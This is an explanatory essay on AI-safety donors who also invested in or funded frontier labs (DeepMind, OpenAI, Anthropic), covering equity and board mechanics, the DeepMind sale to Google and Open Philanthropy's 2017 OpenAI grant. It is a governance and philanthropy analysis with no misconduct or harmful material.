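# Safety philanthropists who also invested in frontier AI labs

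## Who funded AI safety while holding part of an AI lab?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. A small number of rich donors have paid for much of it, and several of them have also invested in frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. These labs are DeepMind, which started in London in 2010 and which Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, which Elon Musk and others set up as a non-profit in 2015; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), he saw the technology as a threat and hoped to steer it. Others invested for much the same reasons.

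### Shares, grants and board seats

A young company usually raises money by selling new shares to outside investors in rounds. The first large round is called the Series A and the second is called the Series B. Each investor gets an equity stake, meaning part-ownership of the company, which can rise in value and may carry voting rights.

Suppose a company and its investors agree that it is worth $40 million before a funding round, and one investor puts in $10 million. The company is now worth $50 million, and the investor owns 20% of it. Later the company issues new shares to other people, which make up a quarter of the new total. The early investor's stake shrinks from 20% to 15%, which is called dilution. The investor can still make money. If the later buyers value the whole company at $400 million, the 15% is worth $60 million, six times the original investment. But dilution reduces any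 influence over the company that came with the stake.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator before it sold shares to the public, describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares that ordinarily have none. The two classes carry identical rights apart from voting and conversion, so an investor can profit as much from Class N shares as from Class A shares while ordinarily having no vote.

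Unlike an investor, a donor who makes a grant receives no shares and makes no profit if the recipient prospers, but the donor can still attach terms. In March 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI as general support, which the recipient may spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states, "This grant is not an investment." Yet as part of the grant, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, which gave Open Philanthropy more influence than many shareholders have.

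A board seat carries one vote on the body that appoints the chief executive and approves major decisions. The other members can outvote its holder, and in most countries the law requires directors to serve the organisation, not whoever nominated them. A board observer may attend meetings and usually sees the board papers, but cannot vote. The investor who leads a round, typically by negotiating its price and terms, often asks for a board seat. Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A but did not take a seat.

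Turning shares into grants takes time. Until a company goes public or is bought, a shareholder who wants to sell has to find a private buyer and often needs the company's consent. DeepMind's investors had to wait until Google bought the company in 2014. Anthropic's early backers waited until November 2026, when the company went public at $83 a share and raised $107.3 billion in the largest IPO on record (Stanciuc, *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). After the first week of trading, the company was worth $1.6 trillion (Dina, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, 2026). Even after an IPO, early holders commonly have to wait some months before they can sell.

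The donor can then sell the shares, pay tax on the gain and give away what remains, or give the shares themselves to a charity or foundation. The charity or foundation can sell them and, in the United States, owes little or no tax on the gain. For shares that have risen a hundredfold, nearly the whole value is taxable gain, so giving the shares directly can make the gift much larger. Tallinn applied the same reasoning to cryptocurrency. He donated it to Faculty AI, a London company, because capital gains tax on converting it to cash would have left less to give, as Kahn reported in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (2020).

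### The cases

Anthropic's announcements give the size of each round and the names of the main investors, but not how much each invested. Tallinn led the Series A of May 2021, which raised $124 million. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation later renamed Polaris Ventures (Anthropic, 2021). Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the Series B of 2022, which raised $580 million. Anthropic listed Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research again, along with Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of Bankman-Fried's close colleagues.

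In the table, "undisclosed" means neither the investor nor the lab has published the figure, even if journalists have reported a rough one. "None announced" means the lab's announcement of the round mentions no special rights for that investor.

| Donor | Lab | Year | Sum | Form | Formal rights | Safety giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | DeepMind | Between 2010 and 2014 | Undisclosed | Equity, through the venture firm Founders Fund | No board seat of his own | $1.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
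| Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind | Between 2010 and 2014 | Undisclosed | Equity | Board seat | $51 million in grants in 2024 alone |
| Elon Musk | DeepMind | Between 2010 and 2014 | Undisclosed | Equity | No board seat | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute |
| Elon Musk | OpenAI | From 2015 | Tens of millions of dollars | Gifts | Co-chair of the board until 2018 | As above |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million over three years | Grant | Board seat for Karnofsky | Part of $7 billion given to all causes |
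| Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic | 2021 and 2022 | Undisclosed | Equity | Led the Series A; no board seat | As above |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Anthropic | 2021 | Undisclosed | Equity | None announced | Mainly through Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving |
| Eric Schmidt | Anthropic | 2021 | Undisclosed | Equity | None announced | At least $10 million, through Schmidt Sciences |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Anthropic | 2021 and 2022 | Undisclosed | Equity | None announced | At least $15 million, to the Cooperative AI Foundation |
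| FTX | Anthropic | 2022 | About $500 million | Equity | None announced | Through the FTX Future Fund, until November 2022 |

This section does not list Tallinn as an OpenAI investor, although Kahn calls him an early backer of that lab too. Semafor, which interviewed him, reports that he offered to pay for OpenAI's safety research and met its staff regularly but never put money in. We follow Semafor because its account is later and more detailed. Tallinn's position at DeepMind is clearer, as SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile on a Singapore conference site, describes him as a former "investor director", meaning a director who sits on the board because of an investment.

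The money in two of the entries came from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, and so funded its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Four years later, their money funded part of Anthropic's first large round. By then Anthropic was run by Dario Amodei, who had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy while he worked at OpenAI.

Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna are plainly safety philanthropists, if the term means someone who gives substantial sums to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Schmidt, who is also in the table, is closer to an ordinary technology investor who also funds some safety research, but his case shows how much an early investment could grow. The Straits Times' *Eric Schmidt’s Anthropic stake set for huge windfall* (2026) reports that he put tens of millions of dollars into Anthropic's Series A and still owned about 1% of the company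 in October 2026. At a company value of $1.6 trillion, that stake would be worth about $16 billion. FTX invested far more, but it collapsed in November 2022, and its creditors got the proceeds of its stake.

### What the donors gave to safety

By Tallinn's own account, he made $22 million of grants in 2021, the year of the Series A (*Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*), and $51 million in 2024 (*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*). Both years fell under a five-year pledge to give annually at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, which came to $14.4 million for 2021 and $42 million for 2024. His minimum giving under the pledge therefore depended on the price of ether, not on the value of any lab. A late November 2026 headline on Forbes.kz, *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), credits Anthropic with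 making him a billionaire.

Much of Tallinn's money moves through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recruits outside evaluators to judge applications. The evaluators estimate how valuable each extra dollar to an applicant would be. The funder then decides how much weight to give each evaluator and can adjust the final sums. The rounds from late 2019 to 2024 listed in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* total about $111 million. Tallinn's share may be smaller, because a round can have more than one funder. In 2025 he was the only named funder, and the evaluators recommended $34.33 million. The largest sums listed in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* were for the AI Futures Project ($2.0 million), the AI Policy Institute ($1.6 million) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ($1.6 million). Nearly $10 million of the round was in matching pledges,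 which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give.

These totals include money for causes other than AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes about $29 million of the 2025 round to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity, with the rest spread over causes such as fertility and longevity. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million of Tallinn's money, and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

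Moskovitz and Tuna give more money, and to a wider range of causes. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has given away $7 billion so far, most of it from the couple's fortune, and was on course to give $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. A good part of that goes to global health and farm animal welfare, so the total doesn't show how much went to AI safety. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $36 million to Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an obvious interest in saying so, though it is hard to name another source that was funding such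 work on that scale a few years ago.

Moskovitz also gives in his own name. In early 2026 he donated $10 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group and one of the oldest organisations in the field. The gift was almost three times what MIRI had just raised in its largest fundraiser, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

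Many of the other funders appear on MIRI's donor list. At the end of April 2026, MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed total donations of $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, $3.4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and $1,631,447 from Tallinn personally. Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, was an important early donor to AI safety but is not a current one. The Thiel Foundation gave MIRI $1,627,000, but it is listed among the past contributors, which means that it has given less than $500 in the last five years.

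Musk's best-known safety gift is the $10 million he gave in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a charity Tallinn co-founded, for research grants. Kahn notes that Musk also helped fund the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

The FTX Future Fund was the shortest-lived of these funders. It opened in February 2022 and within months had committed well over $100 million to causes including AI safety. Its staff resigned that November, as FTX was failing, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. MIRI's list also includes Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, with $132,226.

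Donors and their supporters have defended the investments on three grounds. The first is that someone with a stake in a lab, or a seat on its board, can push it to be more careful. Open Philanthropy justified the OpenAI grant mainly by the hope of such influence. The second is that a safety-minded investor takes the place of a less careful one. Tallinn told Semafor he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". The third is that if the lab succeeds, the profits can pay for safety work that the donor could not otherwise afford.

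## How could money buy influence over a lab, and did it at DeepMind?

An investor's influence makes a lab safer only if it changes the lab's decisions, such as whether to hold back a model or turn down a buyer. Money could change those decisions in several ways, each of which depends on conditions that may not hold. DeepMind is a good test case because its outside investors began investing in 2011 and had all left by the end of January 2014, so the consequences have had more than a decade to appear.

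### From money to a decision

Shares usually carry votes, which shareholders use to elect directors and approve changes to a company's constitution. In Britain, where DeepMind was registered, such a change needs three quarters of the votes cast, so a group with just over a quarter can block it. Investors in young companies also often negotiate vetoes over particular steps, such as a sale. But hardly any safety decisions come to a shareholder vote, because managers decide when to train and release models. A veto over a sale is more promising, since the investor could demand safety terms in return for consent. Even then, the shareholders' agreement may contain a drag-along clause, which lets a majority that wants to sell force the minority to sell too.

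A board seat gives an investor more influence than a vote at a shareholders' meeting. But a director can change a safety decision only if it comes to the board before it is settled and enough colleagues agree to form a majority. A board observer has no vote and can only try to persuade the directors. A seat can also conflict with a donor's campaigning on AI. Tallinn said on the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that he had not wanted a board seat at Anthropic because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced models.

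Investors may also learn things that outsiders do not. Directors see the most, and large shareholders often get regular reports. This information is useful only if the investor understands it and can act on it without breaching confidentiality, for example by warning the founders or paying outside researchers to work on a problem. An investor could also use it to start a competitor.

Money can decide which founders get to start a lab. This could matter more than any vote, because a careful founder makes thousands of choices that investors never hear about. Funding a careful founder works only if the founder could not easily have raised the money elsewhere, stays careful when rivals do not, and keeps control of the company. The investor also has to recognise a careful founder, which is hard. Tallinn told Manifold that lab leaders might acknowledge the risk of extinction because they believe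 in it, or because talented staff take it seriously and are reluctant to work for someone who dismisses it. He thinks many of them are sincere, but an hour's meeting gives an investor little evidence of whether a particular founder is.

A person can gain a founder's trust without owning shares, although that trust often begins with an investment. A founder who respects an investor may ask for advice before a hard decision, and the advice can determine the outcome if the founder is undecided and free to follow it. Trust has little effect if competition or a parent company leaves the founder no choice. Tallinn says he has good relations with the people who run the leading AI companies, but he also said on the podcast that he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

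An investor can also threaten to stop funding the lab. The threat has force when the lab is running short of money and nobody else will provide it on easier terms, but almost none when many other investors are eager to invest. An investor who carries out the threat also loses any influence that came with continuing to fund the lab.

### Why influence is greatest at the start

Suppose an investor owns 10% of a lab and buys no more shares while the lab raises money six times. In each round, the lab issues new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged company, so the investor keeps 80% of their previous percentage. Their stake falls to 8% after the first round, 6.4% after the second, and about 2.6% (10% × 0.8<sup>6</sup>) after the sixth.

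The investor could stay at 10% by buying a tenth of the new shares in every round, and many early investors have a contractual right to do so. But the cost rises with the value of the lab. If the sixth round values the company at $5 billion, including the new money, the new shares cost $1 billion and a tenth of them costs $100 million. Most early backers cannot or will not pay that. An early investor's influence can also shrink by more than its stake does, because each group of new investors may ask for its own board seat and vetoes, and the early investor's right to appoint a director may lapse when its stake falls below an agreed level.

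A new lab may have a dozen staff and no system that could hurt anyone. Its founders need their investors' money and have time for them, but a safety-minded investor has little to ask for. The hard decisions, such as whether to release a model that might help someone make a weapon, come later. By then the same investor has a 2.6% stake and the lab has many other people to listen to. Tallinn described something like this at Anthropic when he told Manifold that each stakeholder has less of a voice as the company grows. He added that events there now move too fast for anyone who doesn't live nearby to follow easily.

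An early investor could try to make their influence last by writing protections into the company's constitution while the founders still need the money, in a form that later shareholders cannot easily remove. Or they could pick founders who will make the right decision years later without being told. Both approaches require the investor to foresee problems that nobody has faced yet.

### Selling or speaking up

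In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied a more general form of this problem: how people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Through exit the organisation loses money or members, while voice works through argument and votes. A believable threat to leave makes managers listen, but when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality often go first, and the organisation no longer hears their complaints. Loyalty can keep them there long enough for voice to work.

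The case for safety-minded investing resembles Hirschman's point about who leaves first. If everyone who worries about AI refuses to own shares in a lab, only people who don't worry about it will own them.

Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared the two responses formally in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). Companies in their model choose between a clean technology and a cheaper dirty one that harms the public. Some people care to some degree about the welfare of others, and the rest care only about themselves. Those who care about others can use exit, by selling shares or boycotting products, or voice, by voting for the clean technology. If a majority of investors care even slightly, voice produces the best outcome for society. Exit does so only if everybody cares a good deal, because when caring investors sell, selfish ones buy the shares at a small discount and the company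 has little reason to change.

A shareholder with a small stake may vote for a costly precaution even if they care only slightly about other people. In an invented example, a precaution costs a company $10 million and spares the public $15 million of harm. Someone who owns 1% of the company loses $100,000 if it takes the precaution, while everyone else gains $5.1 million (the $15 million minus the $9.9 million the other shareholders pay). If the shareholder values a dollar to other people at five cents, that gain counts for $255,000, so they vote in favour. A founder with 20% and the same concern for others would lose $2 million and count the gain to others as $350,000, so they would vote against.

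The result depends on investors spreading their money widely, so that none of them loses much when one company behaves well. It also requires that shareholders get to vote on the harmful choice, that the majority's decision binds the managers, and that voters know roughly how much harm is at stake. When most investors are purely selfish, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales find that exit works better than voice, though neither generally gives the best outcome.

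Most of these conditions fail for a small holder in a private lab. Shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model. Founders and staff often own much of the company and have most of their wealth in it, like the 20% holder in the example. Outsiders know little about what the lab is building. People in AI also disagree more about how likely a catastrophe is than about whether it would be bad, so a well-intentioned majority might still vote the wrong way. The donor may have diversified investments and so be willing to vote for caution, but would still lack a majority.

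Selling existing shares also gives an investor little influence, because the sale takes no money out of the lab. Refusing to buy new shares does deprive the lab of money, at least until someone else buys them. DeepMind's investors tried both speaking up and withholding money, and withholding money had the clearer effect.

### Who backed DeepMind, and why

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis was a neuroscientist who had once designed video games, Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and Suleyman had worked on social policy. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a program that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person, but few investors then took the idea seriously. According to Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit,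 a San Francisco conference that Peter Thiel funded, so that he could get a minute with Thiel.

Hassabis used the minute to talk about chess, which Thiel had played as a boy, according to tianpan.co (2026), a blog that summarises Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*. Hassabis said that much of the game's interest comes from the tension between the bishop and the knight, and Thiel agreed to a proper meeting. DeepMind later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

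Thiel gave money to AI safety, but he doesn't seem to have invested in DeepMind to make it safer. Hodson reports that in a 2009 talk, Thiel said his greatest fear was that the singularity, a hypothetical burst of machine self-improvement, would take too long to arrive. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. He supplied 70% of DeepMind's first funding, but this didn't let him decide how the company would run. He wanted it to move to Silicon Valley, but according to tianpan.co, Hassabis talked him out of it.

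Thiel's money brought a colleague onto the board. Filings at Companies House, the British company register, show that Luke Nosek of Founders Fund and another outsider, David Gammon, became directors on 23 February 2011, and that the company issued new shares two days later. For the next ten months Hassabis was the only founder on a board of three, so the two outsiders could have outvoted him if they had agreed.

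That changed on 23 December 2011, when Gammon left the board and Tallinn, Legg and Suleyman joined. The founders now had three of the five votes, so Tallinn could change a contested decision only by persuading at least one of them. In June 2013 Bart Swanson joined as a sixth director, which made the board three founders and three outsiders. The outsiders could then perhaps have produced a tie, if all three had agreed.

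Tallinn has said that his investment fund did not take part in DeepMind's first round, contrary to the common story that he and Thiel funded the company from the beginning. The fund joined the second and third rounds and ended with about 1% of the company. Companies House records fit this account, showing the next share issues starting five days after he joined the board. As a director he had a sixth of the board's votes, far more than a 1% stake would normally bring. If he influenced DeepMind, it was probably as a director and as someone Hassabis knew, and hardly at all as a shareholder.

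What he achieved there is mostly unknown, because private companies do not publish their board minutes. By 2023 he thought his strategy of investing in labs had failed, as he told Semafor. Even if DeepMind was more careful than other companies of the time, it would be hard to credit him, because Legg was already worried about AI. In a 2011 interview, Legg called it his "number one risk for this century", as tianpan.co recounts. A safety-minded investor is likely to choose a lab whose founders already share his concerns, so it is hard to tell from outside whether he made them more careful.

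Elon Musk came to DeepMind through Hassabis, whom he met at the rocket factory of his company SpaceX. According to the bank LGT, each man argued there that his own project was the most important in the world. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make a return. He was therefore relying on access to information, and he had no board seat. Investing did bring him close to the company, but this had effects he cannot have wanted.

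### Investors and the sale to Google

DeepMind had no product to sell and needed more money each year. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's biography, reports that Thiel had given up on investing more by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The third round was meant to raise $65 million, led by Founders Fund, but Nosek called Hassabis and Suleyman to say that his partners no longer wanted to lead it, according to tianpan.co. The round raised just over $25 million. Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, put in $13.6 million and Founders Fund put in $9.2 million, so everyone else, including Tallinn's fund, contributed a few million dollars at most.

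The blog dates this crisis to late 2013. Companies House lists four share issues that year, three of them between 28 March and 14 June, which suggests that the crisis came earlier. An earlier crisis would have given the founders most of a year to look for a buyer while their money ran down.

Mallaby presents a shortage of money as a main cause of DeepMind's sale to Google. Hassabis had also tired of raising funds, and Google could offer far more computing power than DeepMind could buy. But Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis planned to fund research by designing games. Hodson relied on 25 mostly anonymous sources, and Hassabis refused to speak to him, whereas Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours. Mallaby's version also explains why a founder who prized his independence would give it up. It seems more likely, though Hassabis might prefer to remember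 the sale as forced on him.

If so, investors had a large effect on DeepMind's future by withholding money, for reasons unrelated to safety. Founders Fund's partners doubted that a company with no product and no deadline would pay off. A safety-minded investor might threaten to withhold money to make a lab more careful, but here withholding it pushed DeepMind towards a much larger company. Tallinn could hardly have prevented this, because filling the $40 million gap in that round would have taken nearly twice what he gave away in all of 2021.

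Musk may also have prompted the sale by boasting about his investment in DeepMind to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. *Book review* says this may have been important in Google's decision to buy. When Musk learned of Google's interest, he tried to stop the sale. He told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI, and worked with Nosek on a rival bid. tianpan.co reports that DeepMind's board never received a formal offer, although Nosek was a member. Musk may not have been able to raise enough money without Thiel's backing.

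The founders chose the buyer. Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down after a dinner at which Mark Zuckerberg seemed as excited about virtual reality and 3D printing as about AI. Hassabis wanted an owner who thought AI mattered more. A wealthy investor who wanted DeepMind to stay independent and had an ally on its board could not change his mind.

Google's purchase became public on 26 January 2014. Reported prices range from a little over $500 million to $650 million. Hodson, who gives $600 million, says that Thiel and the other early investors made a return of 5,000%, which on Thiel's £1.4 million would come to about £70 million. At $600 million, Tallinn's 1% was worth about $6 million. According to Companies House records, all six directors had resigned on 24 January and Google's appointees replaced them, which ended the investors' formal influence that day.

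### The ethics board and the attempt to win more autonomy

The founders got an unusual promise from Google in the sale. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported on the day of the announcement that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. tianpan.co lists two further conditions, a ban on military uses and freedom for DeepMind to run its own research from London.

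A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies had backed the promise with a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, signed in the year before the sale. It gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core general-intelligence technology if DeepMind ever built it, and the source believed it gave DeepMind solid legal backing against Google. Another source said all three founders sat on the board.

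This is the outcome a safety-minded investor would most like to claim credit for. Tallinn and Nosek were directors while the founders negotiated, so they may well have encouraged the idea. But accounts of the negotiation credit the founders, and *Book review* describes Suleyman as the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for a board. The founders also had enough bargaining power to make the demand without a 1% shareholder's help, because Google was buying a team of researchers who could leave, and Facebook wanted the same team.

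The board did little. The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on it and whether it had met, and received one answer on the record. In January 2016 Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was going well, and that it was internal. It met only once, according to tianpan.co, and Google's general AI principles later replaced it. Hassabis has since said that such boards probably "wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

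At the only meeting, held at SpaceX, Musk and another technology investor, Reid Hoffman, heard DeepMind's plans. Both men then helped to start OpenAI, and a passage from Mallaby's book quoted in *Book review* describes Hassabis as angry that they had used what they heard to double-cross him. Musk still had access to information about DeepMind after he no longer held shares, and that access helped to create a competitor to the lab he had invested in to watch. It is hard to say whether OpenAI would have started anyway, since Musk was already hostile to Google's control of DeepMind.

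Tallinn told Manifold that Hassabis had hoped to build a comfortable lead, then stop at some point and use the time to make AI safer before anyone caught up. The arrival of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic and xAI, made that impossible. Hassabis may have stayed as careful as he was in 2010, but he could no longer stop without letting others go ahead. For an investor who had backed him because he would be careful at the decisive moment, this was perhaps a bigger setback than the sale.

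His control over DeepMind had narrowed too. In November 2018 Google took over DeepMind's health division. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google's accounts, products or services. Hodson found from freedom of information requests that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals only three days' notice of the change. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

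Meanwhile the founders were trying to win back some independence for the rest of the company. Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal structure. They argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build, and one idea was to adopt a form of company that charities use. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021. The founders had more bargaining power in 2013, when Google was hoping to buy DeepMind, than in 2021, when Google owned all the shares and DeepMind relied on it for money and computing power. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both.

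## What did donors to OpenAI get for their money?

Because OpenAI began as a charity, its first backers could not buy shares in it. Donors who wanted a say in how it developed AI needed a board seat or the founders' goodwill. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant put Holden Karnofsky on the board in 2017. Elon Musk gave about $38 million and served as co-chair. He then asked for control of the charity's planned for-profit company, and left after the other founders refused.

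### The terms of the 2017 grant

OpenAI initially asked only for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader arrangement in which it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it liked, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought that general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership.

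Open Philanthropy reasoned that AI powerful enough to transform the world might arrive within 20 years. If so, the leading labs would matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy could identify only two labs that were trying to build such AI and had the people to do it, OpenAI and DeepMind. It thought close involvement with one of them could make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of people who wanted to do it. Involvement would also leave Open Philanthropy better placed to react to events that nobody could predict ten years ahead.

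Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He meant to press for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), for early analysis of the policy problems that advanced AI might cause, and for good basic research.

Open Philanthropy saw some risks in the grant. When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, which could be dangerous if some breakthroughs had to stay secret. OpenAI had since said that it expected to keep some technology private for safety reasons, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected that some might appear. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy described a more general worry about large grants. A funder that supplies most of an organisation's money may get the blame for its actions, and may also have to choose between giving bad guidance and leaving the organisation accountable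 to almost nobody. Open Philanthropy thought this mattered less at OpenAI, which had other large donors. The write-up does not discuss whether the grant might speed up AI, which later became a common complaint about the grant.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy says it relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI was one of the two leading labs, and at least two of its advisers worked for the organisation it was about to fund. The judgement turned out to be right, and such friendships probably made it easier for a funder to gain access to a lab, but they also made it harder for Karnofsky to oversee OpenAI independently.

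The OpenAI grant was very large for the field. It was sixty times the $500,000 that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI in 2016 and, by one critic's count, larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy expected readers to be surprised, and wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking.

### Was the seat cheap?

Some people thought Open Philanthropy had got its board seat cheaply, since its $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced. One critic argued in 2017 that Open Philanthropy was giving more than money for the seat. If OpenAI accepted a sum that made little difference to it, it must have wanted something else, most likely approval. By becoming a material supporter of OpenAI, a leading funder of AI safety would be vouching for it. On this view, the grant had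 to be much bigger than those to safety organisations, or OpenAI would have looked like just another applicant.

Others gave more mundane reasons for the difference in grant size. OpenAI competed for machine-learning researchers, who earn far more than the mathematicians MIRI wanted to hire. Open Philanthropy had also concluded that MIRI's research agenda had little potential compared with other work it might support. One commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy's own case for the OpenAI grant rested on influence, not on what OpenAI could do with more money. If money wasn't especially scarce, Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI as much as it could use. Its reluctance to dominate a small organisation's budget only partly explains why it didn't.

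Evidence published much later weakens the claim that OpenAI barely needed the money. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes from November 2017 in which cofounder Greg Brockman recorded Musk saying that he had supplied 70% of the cash. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contributions at $38 million. If most of that had arrived by then, OpenAI had received only about $54 million in total, and a promise of $30 million was a serious sum.

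The critic's point about approval is stronger. According to Brockman's notes, Musk was happy to give people who would fund OpenAI "any fancy title". This suggests that Musk, at least, saw positions at OpenAI as an easy way to attract donors. Open Philanthropy, in turn, wanted a respected lab's approval to make worries about AI look more legitimate. Each probably gained some standing from the other, but it is hard to say which gained more.

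### What Karnofsky did on the board

Someone who later reviewed correspondence from the time and spoke to Karnofsky denied that Altman had sold a board seat. By this account, Altman invited Open Philanthropy to take part and would not have minded if it had declined. Young companies commonly offer seats to their main early backers. The account is slightly at odds with Open Philanthropy's statement that it made the proposal itself, but neither version involves much hard bargaining. The published terms mention no veto and no right to choose Karnofsky's successor.

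The same person wrote that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the rest of the leadership to spend time on them. They added that a director's influence is hard to prove, which is fair, since a director can talk a chief executive out of a bad idea in private and leave no record. Another person remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the board seat had led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement kept secret. This may well be true, but it is second-hand and outsiders can't check it. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it would ask whether the partnership made concrete differences to what OpenAI did, but there is little public evidence of such differences.

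Karnofsky defended the grant before the 2023 crisis, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about donations that might do harm in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than the company he would have expected in its place. He also thought people should judge the grant separately from OpenAI's overall record, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. He told Patel that taking part had brought benefits, but he didn't name a decision that went differently because he was there.

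His general views on the job are more revealing. In *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, written after he left OpenAI's board, Karnofsky argued that a charity's directors can do almost anything by majority vote, yet typically meet every few months and know little about the organisation. He added that the chief executive does much to set the agenda, and that only the other directors can remove a director. He insists that the essay is not about any particular organisation. He visited OpenAI weekly, so he should have known far more than the directors he describes.

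Karnofsky recommends that directors stay out of the way most of the time but decide for themselves whether to replace the chief executive and who joins the board. He also recommends that they look hard at anything that reduces their powers, such as a binding agreement with an outside party or the transfer of major activities to an affiliate that the board does not control. OpenAI's board faced most of these matters between 2019 and 2023.

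### Musk's attempt to get control

Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute gave him no say over any lab, but at OpenAI he was a founder as well as a donor. Emails that OpenAI (2024) published show that in November 2015 Altman proposed a board made up of himself, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders. Altman's suggested bylaws required the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. It isn't clear whether the final bylaws included this rule, but it would have given a donor on the board a vote on such releases, which shareholders don't usually get.

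Musk also got more ordinary benefits. Sutskever began sending him updates every two weeks in 2017. Early that year, according to OpenAI, Musk asked it to help fix the self-driving software at his car company, Tesla. Four people, including Sutskever and Brockman, spent significant time on this, and Musk then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had an incentive to make him look self-interested.

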